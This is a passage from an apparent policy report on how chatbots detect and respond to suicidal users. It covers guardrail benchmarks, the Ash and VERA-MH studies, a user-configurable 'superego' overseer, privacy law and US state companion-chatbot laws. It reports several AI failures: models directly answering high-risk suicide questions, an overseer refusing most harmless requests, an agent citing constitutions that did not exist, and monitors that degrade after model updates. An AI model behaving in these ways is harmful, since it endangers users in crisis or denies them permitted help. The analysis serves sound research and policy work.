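A larger Qwen3Guard model nearly closes the gap for Arabic but leaves a wide one for Indonesian. Guardrails don't always do best in English. Llama Guard 4 scored 37.6 in English and 50.2 in Japanese. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 multilingual guardrails, reports recall and false-positive rates as well as F1. The extra rates are useful because a low F1 could mean either that Indonesian speakers in trouble get no help or that the system keeps interrupting harmless conversations.

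All these results can also become outdated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies what happens when a developer updates a chatbot's model but keeps the old probe and threshold. It counts the probe as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A fall can be dangerous because the probe may also have stopped flagging real cases.

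### Detecting suicidal thoughts

Guardrail comparisons test whether software detects harm, while many studies of chatbots and suicide test whether the chatbot replies well. Studies often call both "safety". A chatbot can reply badly to a message that a detector flagged, as the Raine family alleges, or reply well to one that the detector missed. Neither result shows whether the user ends up better off.

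Several US states require operators to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts, but the evidence on detection is weaker than this requirement implies. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Wrigley and Hanson (2026) write that they are "not aware of scalable, highly accurate or universally validated methods" for predicting, outside clinical settings, someone's intent to self-harm or die by suicide. They also report little consensus on which signals are most predictive. In one clinical research method, people fill in brief surveys several times a day, but this depends on their willingness to keep answering honestly.

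Wrigley and Hanson also report a "critical gap" in recognising what a user has written, which should be easier than predicting what they will do. Language models respond well when a user states an intention openly, but inconsistently when the statement is passive or ambiguous. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, though not how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. The evidence comes from pilot studies, so it doesn't establish how often models make this mistake.

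Missed cases also distort public statistics. Many of the state laws require operators to report how many users they refer to crisis services. A missed case produces no referral, so an operator with a poor detector may report a reassuringly low number.

Operators know their detectors miss some content. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT failed to block some content it should have, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

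The most detailed evidence from real conversations comes from Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot can give crisis resources itself, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and shows a helpline banner if it confirms a risk. The classifier has no access to the chatbot's replies.

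To look for missed cases, the team had a language model judge every conversation four times. It flagged 800 conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, using a stricter rule for the second half of the sample. The classifier had already caught 456 of them. Two psychologists reviewed the rest, with a third to settle disagreements, and found a real risk in 80. Ash itself had provided crisis resources in 77 of these. Neither layer had done so in the other three, which involved self-harm but not suicide.

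Three failures in 20,000 conversations is an impressive result for the two layers together, but the classifier alone did much worse. It made 456 detections and missed 80 real cases, a miss rate of 15%, or higher if some of the detections were false alarms. The chatbot responded properly in almost all of the cases the classifier missed. For example, one user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm. The classifier missed later messages written in the code, but the chatbot used the earlier explanation to interpret them and gave crisis resources. These results are good evidence for using two independent layers.

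The true number of failures could be higher than three. The psychologists didn't read the 19,200 conversations that the language model hadn't flagged, so the researchers call their failure rate a lower bound. If one in a thousand of those conversations contained an unnoticed risk without any crisis resources, there would be 19 more failures. The study also didn't measure how often the classifier raised false alarms. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

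Ash's results may not carry over to general chatbots either. As many as 345 of the first 10,000 conversations (3.5%) involved a real risk. That rate could be far higher than ChatGPT's, and so could the share of alarms that are correct.

### Judging the chatbot's replies

Other studies grade the chatbot's replies rather than the detector. Stamatis and colleagues asked newer models the RAND study's 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated each question by how risky it would be to answer. The table shows how often the models answered directly, as judged by a language model.

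| Risk of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.3% |
| Medium | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| High | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These models therefore still showed the inconsistency that the RAND study found in 2025. Newer models weren't reliably more careful, as GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more than twice as often as GPT-5. OpenAI has released several models since then.

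A direct answer is sometimes appropriate. In one of the medium-risk questions, a person with suicidal thoughts asks for advice, and a chatbot should certainly answer. Ash almost never gave a direct answer, even to very-low-risk questions. That may be sensible for a mental health app, but it wouldn't help a student who needs a fact for an essay.

The choice of test can also change the conclusion. GPT-5.2 gave only safe replies to the prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders in SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests. But it gave harmful replies 29% of the time on ten prompts about self-harm and suicide from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared with 0.4% for Ash. The team repeated each prompt 100 times, so the results are precise for those ten prompts but are weak evidence about others. All of these tests ran the models without the surrounding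 safety systems, so they measure the unsafe behavior that oversight has to handle, not how well oversight works.

A single question also can't show whether a chatbot follows up on a worrying answer. VERA-MH, an open test developed at the mental health company Spring Health, therefore simulates whole conversations. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe the current procedure:

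1. A language model plays 100 invented users, of whom 90 have a low, medium or high risk of suicide and 10 have none. The developers recommend two conversations per user, with up to 30 turns each.
2. A second model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. Each answer determines the next question.
3. The answers produce a rating in five areas: detecting a possible risk, asking about it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of AI. A reply can count as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful.

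Bentley and colleagues compared an earlier version with human judgement. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The chatbot failed to flag a possible risk in only 1.5% of their detection ratings. But in 53.3% of the follow-up ratings, it failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In 15.2% of the ratings for guidance to human care, it failed to give a valid 24-hour crisis resource.

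These chatbots usually recognised that something was wrong but often didn't ask the obvious next question, so a test of detection alone would have missed their main weakness. The low rate of missed risks doesn't refute Wrigley and Hanson, because a conversation offers many more clues than one ambiguous sentence, and the clinicians judged that only 27% of the simulated users were reluctant to disclose their thoughts.

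Clinicians don't always agree on what a good reply is. Any two clinicians gave the same VERA-MH rating about 83% of the time. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.77, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the most common disagreement, which was also the most serious, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm".

The clinicians who worked with OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71–77% of cases. Unlike the 0.77 for VERA-MH, this figure is not corrected for agreement by chance. If half of the replies were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, and 71–77% would correspond to about 0.42–0.54 after correction. Disagreement among experts may therefore account for some of the mismatch between their judgments and those of a detector or chatbot.

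VERA-MH's judging model matched the clinicians' majority view well, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81. But it caught only 77–85% of the cases that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on which model did the judging, so a developer that relied on it alone would miss about one in five of those cases.

The simulated users are another weak point. Clinicians found the way these users communicate only somewhat realistic, and in just over a third of ratings, the users were as open about suicidal thoughts as they had been instructed to be. The earlier version had no users under 18, and the current one exists only in English. Belli and colleagues also warn that developers could tune a chatbot to the published set of users.

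VERA-MH's biggest limitation for judging real-time oversight is that it evaluates only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups or escalation to humans. A good crisis banner and a trained review team would not improve a company's score.

OpenAI's own tests also concentrate on replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed difficult conversations found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o: 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, 39% fewer about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. In an automated test on suicide and self-harm, 91% of its replies complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate for ordinary users. OpenAI also set the definition of desired behaviour itself.

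Some risks become clear only over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In internal tests across several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

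Those percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If OpenAI means relative improvements, a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contain mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT unnecessarily cautious with a user for several conversations.

### Whether users are better off

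None of these studies followed users to find out whether a detection or a reply helped them. VERA-MH has no real users, and OpenAI's tests compare replies with its own guidelines. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their benchmark's results apply to outcomes for real people. Stamatis and colleagues studied real conversations and checked whether users received crisis resources, but they didn't check whether anyone used them.

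A reply can fail a test and still help the user. In one of the three failures in the Ash study, the chatbot talked a user through an urge to self-harm but didn't mention a helpline. The user later commented that the urge had gone away. One comment doesn't prove that the reply was adequate, but it does show that whether a user receives a helpline number and whether they feel better are different results.

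Conversely, a response can be safe in isolation but harmful when the chatbot keeps repeating it, as Belli and colleagues point out. A test that graded ChatGPT's referrals in the Raine case one by one might have passed many of them.

Stamatis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that combines earlier results, in which conversational AI reduced symptoms of depression and distress. But this doesn't show whether checking those conversations adds any benefit, or whether a helpline notice during one makes a user more likely to call or more likely to close the app.

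The harm from false alarms is just as uncertain. In a clinic, a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary hospital stay. Stamatis and colleagues expect a false alarm in a chatbot to do much less harm, but they didn't test this.

Operators could answer some of these questions with randomised trials. They could vary the wording of the notice, or whether the chatbot asks directly about suicidal thoughts before showing it, but they couldn't ethically withhold crisis resources. A week later, they could ask consenting users how they were doing and whether they had contacted anyone. Outside researchers would struggle to recruit enough people. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a random group of 100,000 weekly users would include only about 150 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and many of them might not reply. The largest operators have enough users for such a trial, but they have a commercial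 interest in its result.

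## Whose values should be enforced, and how closely may conversations be watched?

Even a detector that never made a mistake would enforce somebody's definition of harm. Suppose a user asks for help with a short story in which the narrator kills himself. One operator might refuse, another might help, and a third might help only adults. Making the software more accurate wouldn't show which operator is right, so it matters who writes the rule and what users can do if they disagree with it.

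### Who decides what counts as harm

The operator mostly decides which values a chatbot enforces. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, aims to maximise users' autonomy within the limits of safety. It contains some fixed rules and many defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a reference point that people can use to understand and criticise the company's choices. Publishing a policy helps by letting people object to its rules, but the operator is free to ignore their objections.

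In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), writes that ChatGPT should help an adult write a short story involving suicide but shouldn't discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing. He acknowledges that privacy, freedom and teenagers' safety conflict. OpenAI puts safety first for teenagers and tries to "treat our adult users like adults". Many people would accept that ranking, but few of them had any say in it.

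A legislature has a better claim to settle such conflicts, since voters can replace its members. However, lawmakers have left much of the decision to chatbot operators. Wrigley and Hanson point out that none of the recent state laws on companion chatbots sets a threshold for ending a conversation. Connecticut's law will require operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so operators will have to guess what a regulator will accept.

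That wording gives clinicians a large role. OpenAI says it already works with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, and outside mental health experts review its definitions and policies. It also showed its principles for teenage users to the American Psychological Association before releasing them, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. Clinicians are the right people to ask whether a reply could make a suicidal person worse, although they often disagree. But they aren't trained to judge how much privacy an adult should give up for a small reduction in risk. OpenAI also chooses which experts to ask and whether to follow their advice.

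OpenAI also asked the public in *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible replies to each. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. People's rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. The mismatches mostly involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

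The 80% agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If it counts pairs of replies, a random ranking would score 50%. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from the model rather than the Spec. Participants judged each case in isolation, so someone could favour allowing erotica without considering children's safety. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and deferred or rejected others. It says it is less likely to change rules that are higher in its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

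That leaves the user, who knows better than any of these bodies which subjects she finds helpful, offensive or painful.

### The superego agent

Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, describe a system that lets users choose the values an overseer enforces. They named it after Freud's term for the conscience. They built it mainly for AI agents that carry out tasks, but it can check a chatbot's replies in the same way, and the researchers mention counselling as one use. It works as follows:

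1. The user picks one or more "Creed Constitutions", which are written sets of rules. Examples include a vegan lifestyle, Jewish dietary law and suitability for schoolchildren. In a prototype marketplace, users can also copy somebody else's constitution and adapt it.
2. She sets how strictly each one applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate).
3. The main model, called the inner agent, proposes an action or a reply, and a compliance enforcer holds it back.
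4. The superego, a separate model, compares the proposal with her constitutions. It also applies a "universal ethical floor", a set of basic rules that her settings can't override.
5. It then allows the proposal, blocks it, suggests an alternative or asks her what she wants.

Two constitutions can contradict each other. Watson and colleagues suggest giving each constitution a weight and choosing the option with the lowest total of weight × severity of the violation, though they have not finished working this out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user wants blunt feedback (weight 2) and no mention of calories (weight 5), and asks what is wrong with her meal plan. A blunt reply that mentions calories once, a violation of severity 1, scores 5 × 1 = 5. A reply that avoids calories but softens the criticism, a violation of severity 2, scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the system would send the softer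 reply. If the dilemma were serious, it would explain the trade-off and ask her.

In published tests on AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 52.6% of harmful requests by itself and 99.4% with the superego. At first, the superego raised its refusals of harmless requests from about 5% to about 75%. With another model, Claude Sonnet 4, the team revised the floor's wording and reduced refusals of harmless requests from about 52% to 2.27%, the same rate as without the superego. The system still refused 96.6% of harmful requests. But the team used results from this benchmark to guide the revisions, so the system may perform worse on unfamiliar requests.

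All of these tests used only the universal floor, so they show that it can work as a guardrail but not whether the system can follow a user's own values. The evidence on that is thin and not very encouraging. When Watson and colleagues loaded 28 constitutions to plan a picnic, the inner agent used only a few of them. It justified its choices by citing a "Rawlsian" and a "Trauma-Aware" constitution, neither of which existed.

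### A user whose settings permit harm

Suppose a woman with an eating disorder writes a constitution called "Discipline". It tells the chatbot to praise fasting and never to mention food or doctors, and she sets it to 5, which makes it an absolute mandate. On the third day of a fast, she writes that she feels dizzy but proud. The inner agent drafts a reply that urges her to eat something and call a doctor. The superego rejects the draft for breaking the mandate and requests another, which congratulates her on her willpower.

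Only the floor can now stop that reply, and it might not. Watson and colleagues intend the floor to prevent overtly harmful, unethical or illegal output, but a sentence of congratulation isn't overtly any of these. The principles they name include bodily autonomy and freedom from violence, and the first could even count in favour of letting her fast. The floor would need a specific rule about self-starvation. That rule would also have to allow encouragement, perhaps in much the same words, for a healthy user who wants it while fasting for Ramadan or Yom Kippur.

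Watson and colleagues acknowledge that an AI aligned with one person could amplify that person's worst impulses, including self-harm, and say this is why the floor is necessary. They also concede that nobody has worked out how to apply such a hierarchy without appearing inconsistent or biased. User settings work well for diet, tone and religious observance, but somebody other than the user must therefore decide which harms to prohibit.

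Whoever writes the floor has a lot of power. In one experiment, researchers planted a rule telling the superego to override requests on a certain topic and have the inner agent write a poem about trees instead. The superego complied at first but began to refuse after repeated attempts. When the researchers edited the floor to permit such overrides, it complied again.

An operator could let users add protections but not remove them. Telling the two apart can be hard, because a setting such as "never mention doctors" looks like an added restriction but could remove a protection. The operator would have to check whether a setting makes the user less likely to get help in an emergency. It could also apply stricter settings immediately but delay looser ones by two days, so that a change made in a crisis doesn't take effect while the crisis is at its worst. Both ideas would need testing.

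### The case against close oversight

Adults are normally free to make choices that others consider bad for them. Xu and colleagues argue that a system should treat a user's account of her situation as evidence rather than as a symptom. They add that a woman managing a chronic illness doesn't need every conversation to end in a crisis protocol. Some interventions severely restrict freedom. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018), a legal critique from Harvard, warned that nobody knew how often wellness checks prompted by companies' suicide predictions led to involuntary hospital stays.

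The best reply is that a person in crisis may not be choosing freely, and that death ends all later choices. Xu and colleagues add that a user who has gradually handed her decisions to a chatbot may be satisfied with the arrangement, so her consent is weak evidence that she is still deciding for herself. This is a good argument for measures a user can ignore, such as a direct question or a helpline number, but a much weaker one for sending the police. It also needs a limit, because if satisfaction counts as a sign of lost autonomy, no user could prove the system wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore want users to be able to dispute the system's assessment.

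Protecting teenagers can also restrict adults. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and, when in doubt, applies the rules for under-18s. If the software mistakes an adult novelist for a teenager, ChatGPT could refuse to help with a suicide scene. In some cases or countries OpenAI may ask for identification, which Altman calls a worthwhile privacy compromise.

Close oversight can also deprive people of help. Xu and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that legal risk will make providers limit anything that might expose them to lawsuits. It also argues that social media companies have already moderated discussion of suicide so heavily that people often continue it in places with less oversight and support.

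But a check can change a reply without ending the conversation, and the Raine family's allegations suggest that a conversation without effective checks can be dangerous. OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between everyday replies written with and without its safety summaries, so extra caution in rare cases needn't spoil ordinary chats. That test doesn't fully answer the objection, because it didn't cover the painful chats that users might be afraid of losing. An operator could learn more by counting the users who leave after a warning and never return.

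Errors may also fall unequally on different groups. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations in standard English but 3% in a dialect that was rare in its training data. If each flag leads to human review, a stranger is three times as likely to read a harmless conversation when it is in the dialect. Raising the threshold for the dialect would reduce these errors but miss more speakers who really are at risk.

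Those figures are invented. The comparisons of guardrails across languages suggest that such gaps are likely, but they don't measure dialects, and Xu and colleagues argue that errors should be distributed fairly without measuring how they are distributed. Switching the checks off would also be unfair, because dialect speakers in danger would lose whatever protection they had. A better option is to publish both error rates for each large group of users and correct the worst ones. Another approach comes from Shim and Arkin's robot, which judged whether patients were yelling by comparing their loudness with their own normal level. A chatbot could similarly learn how a user normally talks, but it would have to store more about her.

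Users who know that software checks their messages, and that a flag can lead to a call to the police, may avoid writing some things. The number of people who do this is hard to estimate because the logs contain only what users send.

Altman wants the law to protect these conversations like those with doctors and lawyers, whose confidentiality also has exceptions. He would allow human review only for the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life. The comparison is reasonable, but doctors don't run a classifier on every sentence, and patients have a rough idea of what a doctor must report. ChatGPT's users know less about what OpenAI will report. In 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI would contact the authorities if a suicidal teenager faced imminent harm and their parents couldn't be reached. OpenAI's 2026 statements mention the police only for danger to others, so a frightened teenager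 can't easily tell what would happen if they confided in ChatGPT.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues for targeted safeguards and parental controls rather than blanket rules. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. Ambrose supports measures for children's conversations about suicide, but opposes age checks for all users, broad content restrictions, mandatory time limits and a ban on chatbots for minors. She prefers a "child flag" that parents switch on when they set up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content, without collecting any more personal information.

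The flag would spare adults from proving their age and let the operator apply stricter rules to children without guessing. Like linked accounts, it does nothing for a child whose parents never switch it on. It also can't help an adult in crisis. Ambrose's advice against "scapegoating" sycophancy is harder to accept, given the evidence that constant agreement can reinforce false beliefs. But her general preference for narrow measures fits the objections above, because a rule aimed at a documented harm gives the operator fewer reasons to watch everyone else.

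### Why detection conflicts with privacy law

The student who failed her exam never mentioned her mental health, but the operator created new information about it when the input check gave her message a self-harm score of 0.15. Wrigley and Hanson explain that such inferences count as protected health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's privacy law, which heavily restrict what companies can do with them. Privacy law also requires operators to minimise the data they collect. Yet the chatbot laws require many of the same companies to look for signs of suicidal thinking, and Oregon's law extends this to "intent", which a user may never state. An operator that improves its detection will usually end up with more sensitive data.

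The conflict also affects how developers build detectors. Realistic training data would come from clinical records, but one standard method of anonymising them removes 18 kinds of identifier and often destroys the context a model needs to learn. If developers keep the context, unusual details may identify a patient. Wrigley and Hanson also warn that where the law lets people withdraw consent, those who use chatbots for mental health support may do so. The training data would then leave out the people the detector most needs to recognise.

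Marks points out in *Medical Versus Social AI Based Suicide Prediction* that HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, covers suicide prediction by hospitals but not by corporations, even though companies use their predictions to trigger interventions. The Petrie-Flom Center's article adds that states may struggle to ban the sale of such predictions. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the Supreme Court struck down on free-speech grounds a Vermont law that restricted sales of pharmacy records.

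Records can do harm without being sold. Scientific American reports that in 2018, US border authorities refused entry to several Canadians who had survived suicide attempts, because of information in a police database. No chatbot was involved, but an operator's list of users with high self-harm scores could be just as damaging if the wrong people obtained it.

Operators have several ways to reduce the conflict:

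| Measure | Privacy benefit | Cost to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the user's device | Scores stay on the device unless there is an alarm | Smaller classifiers may miss more, and the operator can't easily find out |
| Short retention | Less data to leak, sell or hand over | Slow patterns disappear, along with evidence for appeals and audits |
| Inference limited to the current situation | No diagnosis to store | The system may misunderstand behaviour that has a longer history |
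| Human review of extracts only | Reviewers read a few messages instead of a whole history | A murder scene may look like a plan |

For most chatbots, checking on the device keeps the risk score private but not the conversation, which still goes to the operator's servers so that the model can answer. On-device checking is more useful for a chatbot that runs entirely on a phone, or for a simple fact such as Ambrose's child flag.

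Keeping conversations only briefly works well for emergencies but badly for dependence. If an attachment develops over 200 evenings and the operator deletes everything after 30 days, the monitor never has more than 15% of the full history. OpenAI's time-limited safety summaries are a compromise, but they currently cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not dependence.

Showing reviewers only extracts protects users from curious or careless reviewers, but a few messages can be badly misleading. An operator could show the reviewer five messages on either side of the flagged one and require a written reason for opening more. Wrigley and Hanson suggest that human reviewers could also look for cases the model failed to detect. This would expose more people, because reviewers would have to read conversations that nothing has flagged. Wrigley and Hanson also want lawmakers to clarify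 "safe harbours", which would protect operators that make a reasonable effort to balance safety and privacy.

Limiting inference to the current situation, as Xu and colleagues propose, probably intrudes least on privacy. The operator then has no diagnosis that could leak, although the conversation itself may still be sensitive.

### Protecting people without labelling them

Xu and colleagues object to lasting labels partly on privacy grounds, but also because one person can fit several. They describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. A system with separate rules for older, ill and isolated people has to choose which rule to apply. If it always applies the strictest, the person with the most problems faces the most restrictions. If it applies whichever it finds first, the protection is arbitrary. Adding more groups would only create more overlaps.

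They also argue that vulnerability depends on a person's circumstances. Someone may be fine in January but need protection in March, after a divorce or a lost job. The same person may judge medical claims well but be easily hurt by a companion chatbot. A permanent label can't reflect these differences. Being classed as fragile can also be humiliating, and it gives the operator an excuse to ignore what the user says about herself. Users also learn which disclosures lead to restrictions, so some will stop disclosing.

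Xu and colleagues conclude that protection should depend on the user's situation and end when that situation does. Their argument is more persuasive against labelling users than against keeping a record of what they said. If a user described a suicide plan on Monday, she may still be in danger on Thursday, even if Thursday's conversation is about homework. A chatbot with no record of Monday's conversation could miss the meaning of an innocent-looking question. The operator can keep a dated note that she mentioned a plan, without classifying her as suicidal, and delete it after a set time. OpenAI describes its safety summaries as factual notes of roughly this kind, but its announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct them. Until it expired, a mistaken note that a user couldn't dispute would affect her much as a label does.

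## What does the law already require during a conversation?

Legislators have started to make some of these choices for operators. By the start of September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and within two months California and New York had added stricter ones for children. Many of the duties apply during a conversation, when the operator has to show a notice, respond to signs of suicidal thinking, or keep the chatbot from telling a child certain things.

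### What the twelve state laws have in common

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve state laws on companion chatbots. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii already applied when it was written. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. The protocol is usually a condition for offering the chatbot, so an operator without one breaks the law even before anyone uses it. Several states extend the protocol to other dangers, such as severe emotional crises, violence toward others and eating disorders.

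The laws don't all cover the same products. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three, so a chatbot that never asks such questions may fall outside the law even if its users become attached to it. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". The student who asked about sleep might be protected in Colorado but not in Oregon. Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions.

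### Notices that the chatbot is an AI

New York's first AI companion law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, requires a notice at the start of a session and every three hours of continued use, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*. Tobey and colleagues point out that Washington's law goes further than the others because operators must prevent the chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states require this only for minors.

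Colorado's draft rules of August 2026 are the most detailed. For adults, the notice has to appear at the first interaction of each day, whenever the user asks, and at least every three hours unless it stays on the screen permanently. For minors, it has to stay on the screen, in a font no smaller than the largest text on the interface. A voice product without a screen has to play the notice to minors louder than the conversation.

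The draft also defines a continuous interaction, which can include short pauses and span several chats or chatbot characters, so opening a new chat doesn't restart the three-hour clock. Operators that keep a running risk score could use the same definition to decide when to reset the score.

Notices are easy to check, but they address only one of the harms that oversight is meant to prevent. The lonely user whose chatbot criticises her friends probably knows that she is talking to software, and a reminder every three hours wouldn't stop the criticism.

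### Rules for minors

Ten of the twelve laws have extra protections for minors, and New York, one of the two exceptions, has since added its own. Operators typically have to take "reasonable measures" to block sexual content, rewards that keep a child talking, and emotional manipulation. Oregon's law, for example, covers chatbots that simulate loneliness or distress when a child wants to leave. It also requires break reminders at least every three hours.

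Most of these duties start when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to estimate age, although Georgia scales this requirement to the risk that a child could reach sexually explicit features. Under Colorado's draft, the operator has to revise its estimate as new evidence appears, including evidence from the conversation. For example, it would have to consider a supposed adult's repeated mentions of tenth-grade homework. Estimating age therefore also involves real-time monitoring, which can mistake adults for minors and miss some minors.

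Connecticut instead bars operators from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues say Connecticut's list of these interactions is broader than other states' lists, and it includes offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions.

A guardrail may give an operator less legal protection in Connecticut than in most states. Suppose a chatbot would give a harmful reply once in 1,000 conversations, and an output check stops 99% of those replies. In most states, the check is good evidence of reasonable measures. In Connecticut, someone could argue that the chatbot is still capable of failing, because it does so once in 100,000 conversations, and that the operator could foresee this. A court may well read "capable" less literally. Until one does, the cautious choice for an operator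 is to keep minors out, including those who benefit from the chatbot.

### Crisis protocols and "evidence-based" detection

Oregon's law sets out the most specific steps for a user in crisis. The operator must have a protocol that uses "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent. When a user expresses either, the chatbot must provide a referral, contact details and a link to 988, the national crisis line. For users under 25, it may offer a youth peer-support line instead. If the user continues to express such thoughts after the referral, the chatbot must base its further intervention on "clinical best practices and expertise".

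That last duty addresses the failure that the Raine family alleges, in which ChatGPT kept making the same suggestion while the danger grew. An operator in Oregon can't just keep showing the helpline number, unless it can find clinicians who recommend that. But the law doesn't specify when the additional intervention has to begin or what it should be. The law also describes the intervention as something the chatbot provides, so it doesn't clearly require a human reviewer.

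The state laws overlap more than their wording is sometimes taken to show. Tobey and colleagues associate the clinical wording with Oregon and the phrase "evidence-based methods" with Hawaii, but Oregon's law contains both, and Connecticut's also refers to clinical best practices. Colorado and Georgia, like Oregon, require escalation for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis.

Oregon's law does not define "evidence-based". Colorado's draft defines it as a method "validated through empirical research" and scientifically tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that a method does not flag.

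The examples in the draft include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and one question from the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire. These tools depend on someone asking a person questions, whereas a classifier reads whatever the user writes. A chatbot could ask the questions itself, but it would first need a reason to, and finding that reason is the hard part of detection. An operator could also reasonably validate its classifier against people's answers to such a questionnaire, though many users would have to agree to take part.

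The draft doesn't set a minimum for sensitivity or specificity. On a literal reading, a classifier that misses half of all suicidal users could qualify if researchers have tested it properly. The word "validated" presumably rules out the worst methods, but an operator can't tell from the definition how accurate a method must be.

Colorado's draft defines "repeated" signs as ones that recur throughout a user's interactions with the service. To comply, an operator would have to keep some record from one conversation to the next.

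### What Colorado would make operators report

Governor Polis signed Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act on May 29, 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). The act requires an annual report to the state's attorney general, including any metrics he considers necessary to judge whether the safeguards work. He began a rulemaking, which the act didn't require, to clarify the report's contents, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

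Oregon requires operators to publish only the number of crisis referrals and the details of their protocol. Colorado's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require operators to report the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that actually involved a risk of suicide or self-harm, which is a big improvement on reporting the number of referrals alone.

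These figures could still mislead. The detector in the customer-service example raised 1,089 alarms, of which 90 were real, so its operator would report that 8% of its referrals were correct. On the same traffic, a second operator's detector might find only 30 of the 100 users at risk and wrongly flag 10 others. That operator would report that 75% of its 40 referrals were correct, even though its detector missed 70 people at risk and the first missed only 10.

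The draft partly addresses this. Operators would have to describe how they identify cases their protocol missed, which metrics they use, and how the values have changed over time. But they would choose the metrics themselves, so two reports may not be comparable. The descriptions of the protocol could also include the thresholds for escalation, the role of human reviewers, when the operator calls the police, and how the system distinguishes real risk from figurative language. The state could demand records or a demonstration to verify any of this, and the operator would have 30 days to comply.

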